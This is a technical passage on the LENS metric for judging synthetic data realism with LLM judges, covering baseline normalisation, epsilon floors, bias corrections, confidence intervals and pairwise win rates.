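*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared judges with human graders on essays marked from 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the humans and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below. The gap varied with essay quality. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low, so raising every score by the same amount would help the strong essays but make the error on the weak ones worse. Some of this pattern would appear by chance, since an essay that the human graders happened to overrate is more likely to land in the top fifth. In another collection, the same pattern appeared in two of four essay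 sets, was absent in one and was reversed in one.

Label preferences also vary with the model's confidence. In Huang's study, they were largest on dilemmas where the model had almost no preference between the options, and they disappeared where it strongly favored one. Li, He and Li found the same with Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. Its pairs of probabilities summed to 0.13 too much when it was least confident and 0.01 too much when it was most confident.

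The invented table has this problem as well, and the judge's two scores contradict each other mainly when they are close together. In 12 of the 20 items the scores are equal or one point apart, and their sums average 6.1. In the other eight, where one label scores clearly higher, the sums average 4.25. Part of the difference is unavoidable, because scores of 4 and 0 can only sum to 4. But scores two points apart can sum to as much as 6, and all four such pairs in the table sum to 4.

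Another quick check is to compare the average signed deviation from 4, in which errors in opposite directions cancel out, with the average absolute deviation. For Qwen3.8-27B's written probabilities, where the target is 1, the signed average was 0.054 and the absolute average was 0.122, so more than half of the error would remain after subtracting a constant. If the two averages are equal, the errors all run in one direction, but they can still differ in size. In the invented table, both averages are 1.35, although the individual deviations range from 0 to 3.

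Even a judge with the right average can be wrong about many items. In one of Ahmad's tests with balanced examples in the prompt, the judge accepted 55% of 200 answers and human raters accepted 56.5%. But the judge accepted 33 answers that the humans rejected, and rejected 36 that the humans accepted.

The baseline depends on which real items are in the reference set. If the set contains only items that the judge confidently labels as real, it will show little label bias, and the correction will leave most of the bias on borderline synthetic items. Including real items that the judge is unsure about makes the average more representative, but the correction will still be too large for clear items and too small for doubtful ones. If the sums differ mainly between groups that can be identified beforehand, such as short and long items, a separate baseline for each group should work better.

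## The normalisation arithmetic, step by step

LENS turns the four raw scores for each item into one number between 0 and 1, then averages those numbers over both datasets. A higher result means the judge confuses the datasets more, which counts in the synthetic dataset's favour.

### From raw scores to a real share

LENS does most of the arithmetic separately for each list of differences. With the first list, $C_{s,r}$, the baseline for the label "real" is the judge's mean raw score on the $n_r$ real inputs:

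$$z_{r\mid C_{s,r}} = \frac{1}{n_r}\sum_{i=1}^{n_r} g_{r\mid C_{s,r}}(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th real input and $g$ is a raw score from 0 to 4. LENS divides the raw score of each synthetic item $x$ by this baseline, which gives the normalised score $h$:

$$h_{r\mid C_{s,r}}(x) = \frac{g_{r\mid C_{s,r}}(x)}{\max(\epsilon,\; z_{r\mid C_{s,r}})}$$

The epsilon floor $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Replacing "real" with "synthetic" in the same two formulas gives $z_s$ and $h_s$. Both baselines come from real inputs, so $z_s$ is the judge's average answer when asked whether real items are synthetic. A judge that can tell the datasets apart will have a low $z_s$.

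LENS then combines the two labels into the real share:

$$p_{r\mid C_{s,r}}(x) = \frac{h_{r\mid C_{s,r}}(x)}{h_{r\mid C_{s,r}}(x) + h_{s\mid C_{s,r}}(x) + \epsilon}$$

If $\epsilon$ is tiny, adding it here matters only when both raw scores are 0. The fraction is then 0 instead of the undefined 0/0, so an item that resembles neither dataset counts as fully synthetic.

The second list of differences, $C_{r,s}$, gives another real share in the same way, and LENS averages the two:

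$$\hat{p}_s(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,p_{r\mid C_{s,r}}(x) + p_{r\mid C_{r,s}}(x)\,\right]$$

The subscript in $\hat{p}_s$ shows that the item is synthetic. Chen and Zhong divide by the baseline to correct score bias, take the share to correct label bias, and average over the lists to correct order bias.

### One headline worked through

Suppose a judge gives one synthetic headline the raw scores below. The numbers are invented.

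| | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline for "real", $z_r$ | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Baseline for "synthetic", $z_s$ | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Raw score for "real", $g_r$ | 3 | 2 |
| Raw score for "synthetic", $g_s$ | 3 | 3 |
| Normalised score for "real", $h_r$ | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Normalised score for "synthetic", $h_s$ | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Real share, $h_r / (h_r + h_s)$ | 0.333 | 0.348 |
| Uncorrected share, $g_r / (g_r + g_s)$ | 0.500 | 0.400 |

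The corrected value is the average of 0.333 and 0.348, or 0.341. The uncorrected shares average 0.45.

With the first list, the judge answered "likely" to both questions, so both have a raw score of 3. Real headlines average only 1.5 for "synthetic", so this headline scores twice as high on that question as the average real one. With the second list, real headlines average 2.0 for "synthetic", so the same raw score of 3 is only 1.5 times the average.

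### The real items' part of the score

A classifier can make mistakes in both directions, so LENS also measures how far the judge mistakes real items for synthetic ones. The formulas are the same with the roles reversed, and the baselines now come from the synthetic dataset. Writing $w_r$ and $w_s$ for the judge's mean raw scores on synthetic items, and leaving out $\epsilon$, the share for a real item under one list is

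$$p_s(x) = \frac{g_s(x)/w_s}{g_s(x)/w_s + g_r(x)/w_r}$$

If synthetic headlines average 2.4 for both labels, a real headline with a 3 for "real" and a 1 for "synthetic" has normalised scores of 1.25 and 0.417. Its share is 0.417 / 1.667 = 0.25. LENS averages this over the two lists to get $\hat{p}_r(x)$, then takes the mean over all $n_s$ synthetic and $n_r$ real items:

$$\text{LENS}(D_s) = \frac{n_s\,\bar{p}_s + n_r\,\bar{p}_r}{n_s + n_r}$$

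Here $\bar{p}_s$ is the average of $\hat{p}_s$ over the synthetic items, and $\bar{p}_r$ is the average of $\hat{p}_r$ over the real ones. Because every item has equal weight, the larger dataset dominates. Real items make up 17% of the total for the financial headlines (200 of 1,199), 3% for the database queries (30 of 1,030), and 20% to 27% for web navigation.

The real items also add less than you would expect from their number, because $\hat{p}_s$ and $\hat{p}_r$ differ only when individual scores vary around their group's averages. For example, if real items average 3.0 for "real" and 1.5 for "synthetic", and synthetic items average 2.4 for both, a synthetic item with average scores has normalised scores of 0.8 and 1.6, so its share for "real" is 0.333. A real item with average scores has normalised scores of 1.25 and 0.625, so its share for "synthetic" is also 0.333.

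### What the division does to the odds

As long as both baselines are above the floor, the real share simplifies to

$$p = \frac{g_r}{g_r + k\,g_s}, \qquad k = \frac{z_r}{z_s}$$

The odds of "real" are the share for "real" divided by the share for "synthetic", and they become

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{g_r}{g_s}$$

For each list, the correction divides every item's odds by one constant, $k$. In the worked example, $k$ is 2 for the first list, so odds of 1 become 0.5. For the second list, $k$ is 1.25, so odds of 0.667 become 0.533.

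Dividing all the odds by the same number can't change the order of the items under that list, and it does little to separate real items from fakes. In the previous section's invented table of ten real and ten fake headlines, the real ones average 3.1 for "real" and 2.0 for "synthetic", so $k$ is 1.55. The correction lowers the average share from 0.63 to 0.54 for the real headlines and from 0.35 to 0.26 for the fakes, so the gap between them stays at about 0.28.

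The order of items can change slightly once LENS averages the two lists, because each list has its own $k$. For example, suppose one item has raw scores of 3 for "real" and 1 for "synthetic" under the first list, and 1 and 3 under the second. A second item has scores of 1 and 4 under the first list, and 3 and 1 under the second. With the constants from the worked example, the first item scores 0.500 and the second 0.475 before the correction. After it, they score 0.405 and 0.408, so the second item ranks higher.

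The correction cannot change a raw score of 0. If an item scores 0 for "synthetic" and anything above 0 for "real", its real share is 1 whatever the baselines are. An item that the judge calls "very unlikely" to be synthetic therefore gets the same share whether the judge calls it "unlikely" or "very likely" to be real.

Between datasets, the correction can change the order a great deal. Each candidate has its own rubric and therefore its own $k$:

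| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores of every synthetic item ("real", "synthetic") | 3, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Baselines ("real", "synthetic") | 3.6, 1.2 | 3.0, 2.5 |
| $k$ | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Uncorrected share | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Real share | 0.33 | 0.45 |

Candidate 1 looks better until the scores are compared with those for real items. Under its rubric, the judge rarely rates a real headline as synthetic, so even a 2 on that question is well above normal. This is the main way LENS's correction can improve a ranking, but also the main way it can make one worse, because a high $k$ may reflect the judge's skill as well as its bias.

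A team could also let $k$ vary within a dataset. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) tests corrections that use a separate baseline for each value of a known shortcut, such as the gender of the person in a biography. These corrections can reorder items from different groups, which a single constant can't do.

### Dividing by less, and averaging the logarithms

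Dividing by the full baseline is one option, but the correction can also be partial. *AnyJev Technical Report* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads a model's choice among fixed options from its next-word probabilities. The tool estimates the model's general preference for each label, raises that estimate to the power 0.75 and divides by the result, so part of the preference remains. In the worked example, replacing $k$ with $k^{0.75}$ gives 0.367, between the fully corrected 0.341 and the uncorrected 0.45. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.75 by comparing results with known correct answers, which a team using LENS usually doesn't have.

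They also warn that their correction lowers accuracy when the inputs used for the estimate have a very uneven mix of true labels. LENS's reference set is as uneven as possible, because every item in it is real.

Their tool corrects for option order by rotating the list until each option has been in each position, then averaging the log probabilities. If an option's position multiplies its odds by a fixed factor, those factors cancel exactly. They don't cancel exactly when the probabilities themselves are averaged, as LENS does with its two lists. Suppose the true odds of "real" are 0.5, and a preference for the letter A multiplies the odds of whichever dataset is called A by 4. The real dataset is A in one list and B in the other, so its odds become 2 and 0.125. The corresponding shares are 0.667 and 0.111, which average 0.389. Averaging the log odds instead recovers the true share of 0.333.

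This is a smaller problem for LENS than it appears, because a fixed factor would also affect the real items, and the baselines would remove it. The choice of average matters for any bias the baselines don't remove, though both methods give 0.341 in the worked example. Logarithms also fail when a raw score is 0, which is common on LENS's scale but rare among a model's probabilities.

Fixed factors are only an approximation. On two tasks with 20 options, reversing the list changed about 33% of answers. After Zhang and colleagues averaged over the rotations, reversing it still changed 14% of answers on one task and 18% on the other. An exact correction would have reduced both figures to zero.

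### Multiplied and added bias

Whether division removes a bias depends on how the bias enters the scores. Suppose a synthetic item deserves a 1 for "real" and real items deserve a 3 on average, so the correct ratio is 0.333:

| Judge | Item's score | Real average | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.333 | −2.0 |
| Multiplies every score by 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.9 | 0.333 | −2.6 |
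| Adds 1 to every score | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.500 | −2.0 |

Division removes the multiplied bias completely but leaves the added one, which makes the item look much more realistic than it is. Subtraction does the reverse. LENS can also remove a different multiplier for each label, because each label has its own baseline.

A judge's bias can't be purely multiplicative on a scale with a maximum score. If the maximum is 4, a judge that inflates scores by 30% would have to turn a 4 into a 5.2, but it can only answer 4. Real items score highest for "real", so they would reach this limit first. This would make their baseline too low and the synthetic items' normalised scores too high.

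An older method for correcting label probabilities also involves choosing between division and subtraction. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 the text "N/A" in place of a film review, and it assigned a 61.8% probability to the label "positive". They treated the excess over 50% as bias and divided each label's probability for a real review by its probability for "N/A". This kind of correction raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points across their tasks. Division worked better for classification, while subtraction worked better for generating text, where there are about 50,000 possible next tokens.

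That result gives LENS some support, since the judge's task is also classification. But LENS's 0 is a code for "very unlikely" and lacks the fixed meaning of a probability of 0.

Judges' errors on rating scales often look like a mixture of the two kinds. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, 29 of 33 judge configurations scored below the workers' own ratings on average and four scored above. The median difference was −1.18 points on a nine-point scale, and Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest, at −3.23. The average doesn't reveal the type of bias, because a judge can get from 6 to 4.8 by subtracting 1.2 or by multiplying by 0.8. The spread of the scores helps distinguish the two. GPT-OSS-120B, scoring one item at a time, was 0.12 points too high on average, but its scores had 83% of the workers' spread. Multiplying by 0.83 would have lowered the average, so this judge seems to have compressed its scores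 from both ends.

This kind of compression makes synthetic data look better than it is. A judge that moves every score halfway towards 2 turns a deserved 1 into 1.5 and a deserved 3 into 2.5, so their ratio rises from 0.333 to 0.6. Neither dividing by a constant nor subtracting a constant can undo the compression.

Other evaluations correct judges on the scale of the logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. Subtracting $\ln k$ from a logit divides the odds by $k$, so LENS's correction is equivalent to subtracting $\ln k$ on this scale. The judges in the benchmark *GIM* (2026) differ in leniency by up to 1.10 logits, a factor of three in the odds. Switching judges without a correction moves a model's estimated ability by up to 0.36 logits, and subtracting each judge's own offset reduces the error to 0.06 or less. This is encouraging for corrections that use one constant, but *GIM*'s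 offsets come from a statistical model fitted to several judges together, while $k$ comes from two averages of one judge's scores.

### Why the numbers behind the words matter

Storing the five answers as 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 4 adds 1 to every score. Division doesn't remove an added constant, so the result changes even though the judge's answers are the same. In the worked example, the result rises from 0.341 to 0.388.

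The average realism scores from Kapenekakis and colleagues show the size of the effect on actual data. According to the abstract, real records average 4.7 on a scale of 1 to 5, records from Amalgam 3.8 and records from an earlier generator 3.3. The paper reports these averages without dividing them. Dividing by the real average would put Amalgam at 81% of the real level and the earlier generator at 70%. If the same answers were stored as 0 to 4, the figures would be 76% and 62%.

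Both generators share one baseline there, so their order can't change. The order of LENS's candidates can change because their baselines differ. Suppose one candidate averages 1.0 for "real" against a baseline of 2.0, and another averages 1.8 against a baseline of 3.5. Their ratios are 0.50 and 0.51, so the second is ahead. If we add 1 to every average and baseline, the ratios become 0.67 and 0.62, and the first is ahead.

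Even spacing is an assumption too. The codes 0 to 4 imply that "unsure" is as far from "likely" as "likely" is from "very likely", and nothing in the judge's answers establishes that. According to *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), treating ordered categories as evenly spaced numbers produces systematic reversals in estimated effects, and more data doesn't fix them. The alternative it describes is the many-facet Rasch model, which *LLM Judges as Raters* also uses. In simplified notation, the probability of score $j$ is

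$$P(X = j) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{m=1}^{j}(\theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_m)\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the ability of the model under test, $\delta$ is the difficulty of the item, $\alpha$ is the judge's severity and $\tau_m$ is the threshold for moving up to score $m$. The thresholds needn't be evenly spaced. The formula uses only the order of the answers, so storing them as 0 to 4 or 1 to 5 makes no difference. A severe judge divides the odds of each higher score against the one below it by the same factor, $e^{\alpha}$.

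LENS has no such protection, but a team can check how much the coding matters by recomputing its ranking from the stored answers with codes of 1 to 5. The team can then treat any candidates that change places as tied.

This works because LENS's judge answers in words and the code converts them to numbers afterwards. If the prompt asks for a number, changing the scale may also change the judge's behaviour. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) found that judges from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families were highly sensitive to the score range they were given when rating summaries.

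### Finding the neutral point

An item that matches the real averages on both questions has two normalised scores of 1, so its real share is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. A typical real item therefore gets roughly 0.5, and a perfect synthetic dataset would get about 0.5 as well. This means that a real share of 0.5 doesn't give an item a 50% chance of being real.

A share of 0.5 is only roughly neutral, because the average of the shares usually differs from the share computed from the averages. Suppose every real item scores $z_r$ for "real", while half of them score 0 for "synthetic" and half score 2. The baseline $z_s$ is then 1, so the normalised scores are 1 for "real" and either 0 or 2 for "synthetic". The real shares are 1 and 0.333, which average 0.667. A synthetic dataset that scores 0.6 would seem more realistic than real data if 0.5 were the standard, but its score is below the real data's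 average of 0.667.

Variation in the "synthetic" scores raises the average share, because a score below the baseline adds more to the share than a score equally far above it takes away. Variation in the "real" scores lowers the average. For example, if real items all match the baseline for "synthetic" and score 2 or 4 equally often for "real", the average share is 0.486. This second effect is usually smaller, because real items usually have low "synthetic" scores, which therefore vary more in proportion to their baseline. The neutral point therefore tends to lie above 0.5, and for the ten real headlines in the invented table it is 0.54.

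Blank reference inputs cause less trouble than real headlines, which differ from one another far more. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* notes that dividing class probabilities by their averages over three content-free inputs ("N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string) gives those inputs equal probabilities for every class.

The real items pull the LENS total back towards 0.5, but only in proportion to their number. If the real and synthetic scores had the same distribution, each real item's "synthetic" share would be 1 minus its "real" share. An average "real" share of 0.54 for the synthetic items would then mean an average "synthetic" share of 0.46 for the real items. With equal numbers of each, the total would be 0.5. With 999 synthetic and 200 real headlines, it would be 0.527, and with 1,000 synthetic and 30 real database queries, it would be 0.538.

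Measuring the neutral point is better than assuming it. The team has the judge answer the same four questions about the held-back real items and computes $\hat{p}_s$ for each item as if it were synthetic. The average of these values is the neutral point, and the team compares it with the average of $\hat{p}_s$ over the synthetic items alone.

Every candidate needs its own neutral point. A candidate that averages 0.55 against a neutral point of 0.60 is further from real data than one that averages 0.50 against 0.51, even though its average is higher. Detecting small differences requires many held-out items. The real shares in the invented table have a standard deviation of about 0.22, so a neutral point measured on 50 such items would have a standard error of about 0.03, and one measured on 200 about 0.015.

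## Small baselines and the epsilon floor

Dividing by the baseline works well when the baseline is large. The baseline for the label "real" is usually large, because a competent judge rates most real items "likely" or "very likely" to be real. But the baseline for "synthetic" gets closer to 0 as the judge gets better. LENS uses the constant $\epsilon$ to keep the division from failing, and the value of $\epsilon$ can change the results.

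### Two jobs for one constant

LENS uses $\epsilon$ both as the floor under each baseline and as the term added to the denominator of the real share. In their paper, Chen and Zhong describe it only as a small constant and don't give its value. The README for their code names the script that computes LENS but doesn't give the value either.

It's safer to use separate constants for the floor and for the small term in the denominator of the share. The denominator term can be tiny, such as 0.000001, but the floor has to be much larger to be useful, because it stands in for an average score on a scale from 0 to 4. If one constant is used for both, raising it to 0.5 also lowers every share. An item that matches the real averages on both questions would then get 1 / (1 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.40 instead of 0.50. The examples below vary only the floor and keep the denominator term at 0.000001.

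Because of that term, an item with two raw scores of 0 counts as fully synthetic if it is synthetic and fully real if it is real. Both cases count against the synthetic dataset, even though the judge has identified neither item. If there are more than a few such items, they are worth reading, because they may have a formatting fault.

### When a baseline reaches zero

With 20 real items, the smallest baseline above 0 is 0.05, which occurs when one item scores 1 and the rest score 0. Suppose a judge is good enough to give 98% of real items a 0 for "synthetic". The chance that every item in the reference set scores 0 depends heavily on the size of the set:

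| Task in Chen and Zhong's experiments | Real inputs | Smallest baseline above 0 | Chance of a baseline of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | 20 | 0.05 | 67% |
| Database queries | 30 | 0.033 | 55% |
| Image classification | 100 | 0.01 | 13% |
| Financial headlines | 200 | 0.005 | 2% |

The 65 candidate datasets for web navigation have two lists of differences each, so a judge this good would produce about 87 zeros among the 130 "synthetic" baselines. Chen and Zhong don't report how many of their baselines were zero. Their judges were probably weaker, at least on the harder tasks.

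Take a synthetic item that matches the real average for "real", so $h_r = 1$, and has a raw score of 1 ("unlikely") for "synthetic". Its real share depends on what the judge answered about the 20 real items:

| "Synthetic" scores of the 20 real items | Divisor | $h_s$ | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0, floor of 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 |
| One 1, the rest 0 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.048 |
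| One 2, the rest 0 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.091 |
| One 4, the rest 0 | 0.20 | 5 | 0.167 |
| Any of these, floor of 0.5 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.333 |

One real item can therefore move the share from almost zero to 0.167. The floor of 0.5 removes this sensitivity, but it also hides real differences between baselines below 0.5.

A different problem occurs when a synthetic item has a raw score of 0 for "synthetic". If every real item also scored 0, the judge gave this item the same score as the real ones, so its share should be the neutral 0.5. But a raw score of 0 gives a share of 1 whatever the divisor, so raising the floor doesn't help.

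With a zero baseline and a tiny floor, every item gets a share of almost exactly 0 or 1, so the average is the proportion of items that scored 0 for "synthetic". This proportion is a reasonable statistic, but it isn't comparable with the average for a candidate whose baseline is 0.5.

Averaging the shares limits the distortion from a small baseline. Suppose 60 of 100 synthetic items score 0 for "synthetic" and 40 score 1, with $h_r = 1$ throughout. The average share is 0.600 if the baseline is 0, 0.619 if it is 0.05 and 0.667 if it is 0.20. For the same three baselines, the average normalised score for "synthetic" would be 400,000, 8 and 2.

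The floor can also act on the other half of LENS, where the baselines come from the synthetic dataset. If the synthetic items are obvious fakes, their average for "real" is close to 0. This matters less because the real items' shares for "synthetic" are then close to 0, as they should be for a bad dataset. If the floor ever acts on the baseline for "real" from real items, most likely the judge can't do the task or someone has swapped the dataset names.

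### Sampling error in the baseline

A baseline can be well above 0 and still be too noisy to divide by. Suppose 20 real headlines get these raw scores for "synthetic": fourteen 0s, three 1s, two 2s and one 3. The baseline is 10 / 20 = 0.5, the standard deviation $s$ is 0.89, and the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n_r}} = \frac{0.89}{\sqrt{20}} \approx 0.20$$

This standard error is 40% of the baseline. With 200 headlines in the same proportions, it would be 0.06, or 12% of the baseline. The baseline for "real" has far less relative error because it is larger. If it were 3.0 with the same standard deviation, its standard error would be under 7% of its value even with 20 headlines.

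Chen and Zhong run the judge at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness from its answers. Asking about the same 20 headlines again would therefore add almost no information, so reducing the error requires more headlines.

Noise in a divisor also biases the result upwards. If the true baseline is 0.5, a sample average of 0.3 turns a raw score of 1 into 3.33, while an average of 0.7 turns it into 1.43. The two errors are equally large, but the ratios average 2.38, not 2. For moderate errors, the average of the reciprocal is approximately

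$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{\hat z}\right] \approx \frac{1}{z}\left(1 + \frac{\text{SE}^2}{z^2}\right)$$

where $\hat z$ is the measured baseline and $z$ the true one. In the example, this makes normalised scores about 16% too high on average with 20 headlines and 1.5% too high with 200.

The approximation leaves out extreme cases. If 70% of all real headlines would score 0, a sample of 20 will be all 0s about once in 1,250 draws. With a floor of 0.000001, that draw gives a normalised score of a million, which raises the long-run average from about 2 to about 800.

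The real share is much less affected, because it can't go below 0 or above 1. For an item with $h_r = 1$ and a raw score of 1, noise in this baseline lowers the share by about 0.01 on average. The error in any single run is much larger, though, and it shifts all of a candidate's items in the same direction, so scoring more synthetic headlines would not reduce it.

### Intervals for a baseline and a ratio

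The bootstrap is the easiest way to estimate the uncertainty of a complete LENS score. It resamples the real items and the synthetic items separately, with replacement, keeping each item's four raw scores together. It then recomputes the baselines, the shares and the final average. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a 95% interval. This reuses the saved raw scores, so it needs no new judge calls.

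If several candidates share a reference set, each repetition should use the same draw of real items for all of them. An unusual headline then affects every candidate, so some of its effect cancels out in the comparison. The resulting interval is calculated for a fixed rubric, so it leaves out the variation that arises when new real inputs also produce a new rubric.

However, the bootstrap is unreliable for small samples. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated many kinds of evaluation data and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. For yes-or-no scores, 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true average 69% of the time with 15 items, 80% with 30 and 91% with 100. For five-point ratings, they contained it 92% of the time with 15 items. A low "synthetic" baseline probably behaves more like the yes-or-no data, since nearly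 every score is 0.

The bootstrap fails when all 20 real items score 0. Every redrawn set also consists of 0s, so the interval for the baseline runs from 0 to 0. But 20 zeros are weak evidence that the true baseline is 0. An exact calculation (the Clopper–Pearson interval) shows that up to 17% of all real items could still score above 0. If those items all scored 1, the true baseline would be 0.17. With 200 zeros, the limit is about 2%.

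Arawjo recommends calculating the interval for the average of a bounded score on the logit scale, with Clopper–Pearson as the fallback when the interval has no width. In the simulations, this method contained the true average 95% to 96% of the time on five-point ratings at every sample size. A team divides the baseline by 4 to put it between 0 and 1, computes the interval for its logit, and converts the limits back. For the baseline of 0.5, a standard version gives 0.21 to 1.08 with 20 headlines and 0.39 to 0.63 with 200. The share of an item with $h_r = 1$ and a raw score of 1 then lies between 0.17 and 0.52 with 20 headlines, and between 0.28 and 0.39 with 200.

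Fieller's method gives an interval for the ratio of two averages, such as the synthetic items' average score divided by the real baseline. It tests every possible ratio $\theta$. If $\theta$ is the true ratio, then $\bar g - \theta \hat z$ should be close to 0, where $\bar g$ is the synthetic average. The method keeps each $\theta$ for which

$$(\bar g - \theta \hat z)^2 \le t^2\left(\text{SE}_g^2 + \theta^2\,\text{SE}_z^2\right)$$

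Here $t$ is the usual critical value, about 2.1 for 20 real items. Suppose the synthetic headlines average 1.0 for "synthetic" with a standard error of 0.04, so the ratio is 2:

| | 20 real headlines | 200 real headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the baseline | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary symmetric interval | 0.3 to 3.7 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Fieller's interval | 1.1 to 11.9 | 1.6 to 2.7 |

With 20 headlines, the symmetric interval includes ratios below 1, which would mean the judge rates real headlines as more synthetic than the synthetic ones. Its upper limit is also far too low. Fieller's interval correctly reflects the possibility that the true baseline is much smaller than 0.5.

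If the baseline is less than $t$ standard errors above 0, Fieller's interval has no upper limit. With 20 real items, this happens when one, two or three score 1 and the rest score 0. The missing limit is a fair description of the data, which can't rule out a true baseline very close to 0. The method treats both averages as roughly normal, so it's only approximate when most of the baseline scores are 0. It also covers only a single ratio, so a complete LENS score still needs the bootstrap.

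### Alternatives to a tiny floor

One option is to tie the floor to the baseline's standard error, so that the floor falls as the reference set grows. The floor is needed when the baseline's scores are all 0, but a standard error computed from those scores would also be 0. A team can instead compute it from the typical standard deviation across all its candidates. If that is 0.89, one standard error is 0.20 with 20 real items and 0.06 with 200.

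Another is to pull each baseline towards a typical value, which statisticians call shrinkage. It has the same effect as adding $m$ imaginary real items with an average score of $\mu$:

$$z' = \frac{n_r\,\hat z + m\,\mu}{n_r + m}$$

The average baseline across the candidates is a natural choice for $\mu$. A standard choice for $m$ is the variance of scores between items divided by the variance of the true baselines between candidates. If these are 0.79 and 0.10, $m$ is about 8. The imaginary items matter less as real evidence accumulates. With $\mu = 0.5$, twenty zeros give a baseline of 4 / 28 = 0.14, and two hundred give 0.02.

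Arawjo suggests a similar step for a different problem. If a judge agrees with human raters on every item in a small sample, the software will treat the judge as perfect. Arawjo proposes adding two invented items on which the judge is slightly wrong, once in each direction, and disclosing them. Imaginary items in a LENS baseline should also be disclosed.

Storing the answers as 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 4 also prevents small baselines, because no average can be lower than 1. This adds 1 to both the item's score and the baseline, so an item that scores the same as the real ones gets a ratio of 1 and a share of 0.5. No other change to the division described here fixes the case where the item and all the real items score 0. However, storing the answers this way can reorder candidates even when no baseline is small.

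The last option is to subtract:

$$d = (g_r - z_r) - (g_s - z_s)$$

Subtracting a baseline of 0 causes no problems, and an error of 0.05 in a baseline changes the result by exactly 0.05. After subtraction, the real items used for the baseline average exactly 0, so they don't need a separate estimate of the neutral point. However, subtraction doesn't remove bias that multiplies the score.

The table compares the options for 20 real items and a synthetic item that matches the real average for "real":

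| Method | All real items score 0, this item scores 1 | One real item scores 4, this item scores 1 | All real items score 0, this item scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of 0.000001 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Floor of 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Floor of one standard error (0.20) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Shrinkage with $m = 8$, $\mu = 0.5$ | 0.13 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Answers stored as 1 to 5 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
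| Difference $d$ (neutral value 0) | −1.00 | −0.80 | 0.00 |

Shrinkage is probably the best choice for a team that wants to stay close to LENS, because it keeps the original scale and barely changes large, well-measured baselines. Differences are a good check on it because they don't depend on a divisor.

### Repeating the analysis with other floors

Whichever method a team uses, it should check whether the ranking depends on that choice. Suppose two candidates each have 20 real items and $h_r = 1$ throughout. Candidate 1 has a "synthetic" baseline of 0, and 60% of its synthetic items score 0 and 40% score 1. Candidate 2 has the baseline of 0.5 from the sampling example, and 45% of its synthetic items score 0 and 55% score 1.

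| Floor | Candidate 1: average share | Candidate 2: average share | Candidate 1: gap to neutral point | Candidate 2: gap to neutral point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.600 | 0.633 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | 0.619 | 0.633 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.636 | 0.633 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.667 | 0.633 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.733 | 0.633 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

The winner by average share changes between a floor of 0.05 and one of 0.1, and the data give no reason to prefer either value. The last two columns subtract each average from the candidate's neutral point, assuming that the held-back real items score like the reference set. The neutral point is 1.00 for candidate 1, because all its real items score 0 for "synthetic", and 0.78 for candidate 2. By this measure, candidate 2 is closer to real data at every floor. The neutral point has to use the same floor as the synthetic scores, or the comparison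 loses this consistency.

A report on the results should give the value of the floor and the number of baselines it replaced. Each candidate has eight baselines, one for each combination of two labels, two lists of differences and two datasets. The smallest baseline and the number of items with two raw scores of 0 are also useful to readers. Repeating the analysis at four or five floors from 0.000001 to 0.5 shows how much the choice of floor matters.

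With a small reference set, the team can also recompute the ranking with each real item left out in turn. For 20 items, this takes 20 recalculations and no new judge calls. If leaving out any one item changes which candidate comes first, the team should treat the leading candidates as tied until it has collected more real inputs.

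## Pairwise comparisons and real-against-real baselines

In LENS, the judge rates one item at a time. Many safety researchers instead show the judge two transcripts, one simulated and one real, and ask which is more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of these comparisons in which the judge picks the simulated one. This rate should be about 50% if the judge cannot tell the two apart, and it is 0% if the judge always can.

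A forced choice makes score bias harmless, because a judge that rates everything "likely" still has to pick one of the two transcripts. It can also give finer results. When Kissane and colleagues measured the same audits both ways, the ratings from 0 to 10 clustered around a few values, while the win rates varied smoothly. But one transcript has to come first, so position bias can affect the judge's choice.

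### Running both orders

Suppose a judge picks the second of two equally realistic transcripts 65% of the time. If a team always puts the simulated transcript second, the simulated transcripts will seem more realistic than the real ones. The standard remedy is to run every pair in both orders and average the results. The simulated transcript then wins 35% of the time when it comes first and 65% when it comes second, which averages 50%. LENS averages over its two lists of differences for a similar reason.

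Repeating a comparison in the same order won't reveal position bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments. They measured repeat reliability by giving a judge the same comparisons three to five times at temperature 0. They measured position bias by running pairs of chatbot answers in both orders and calculating how far the win share of the answer shown first was from 0.5.

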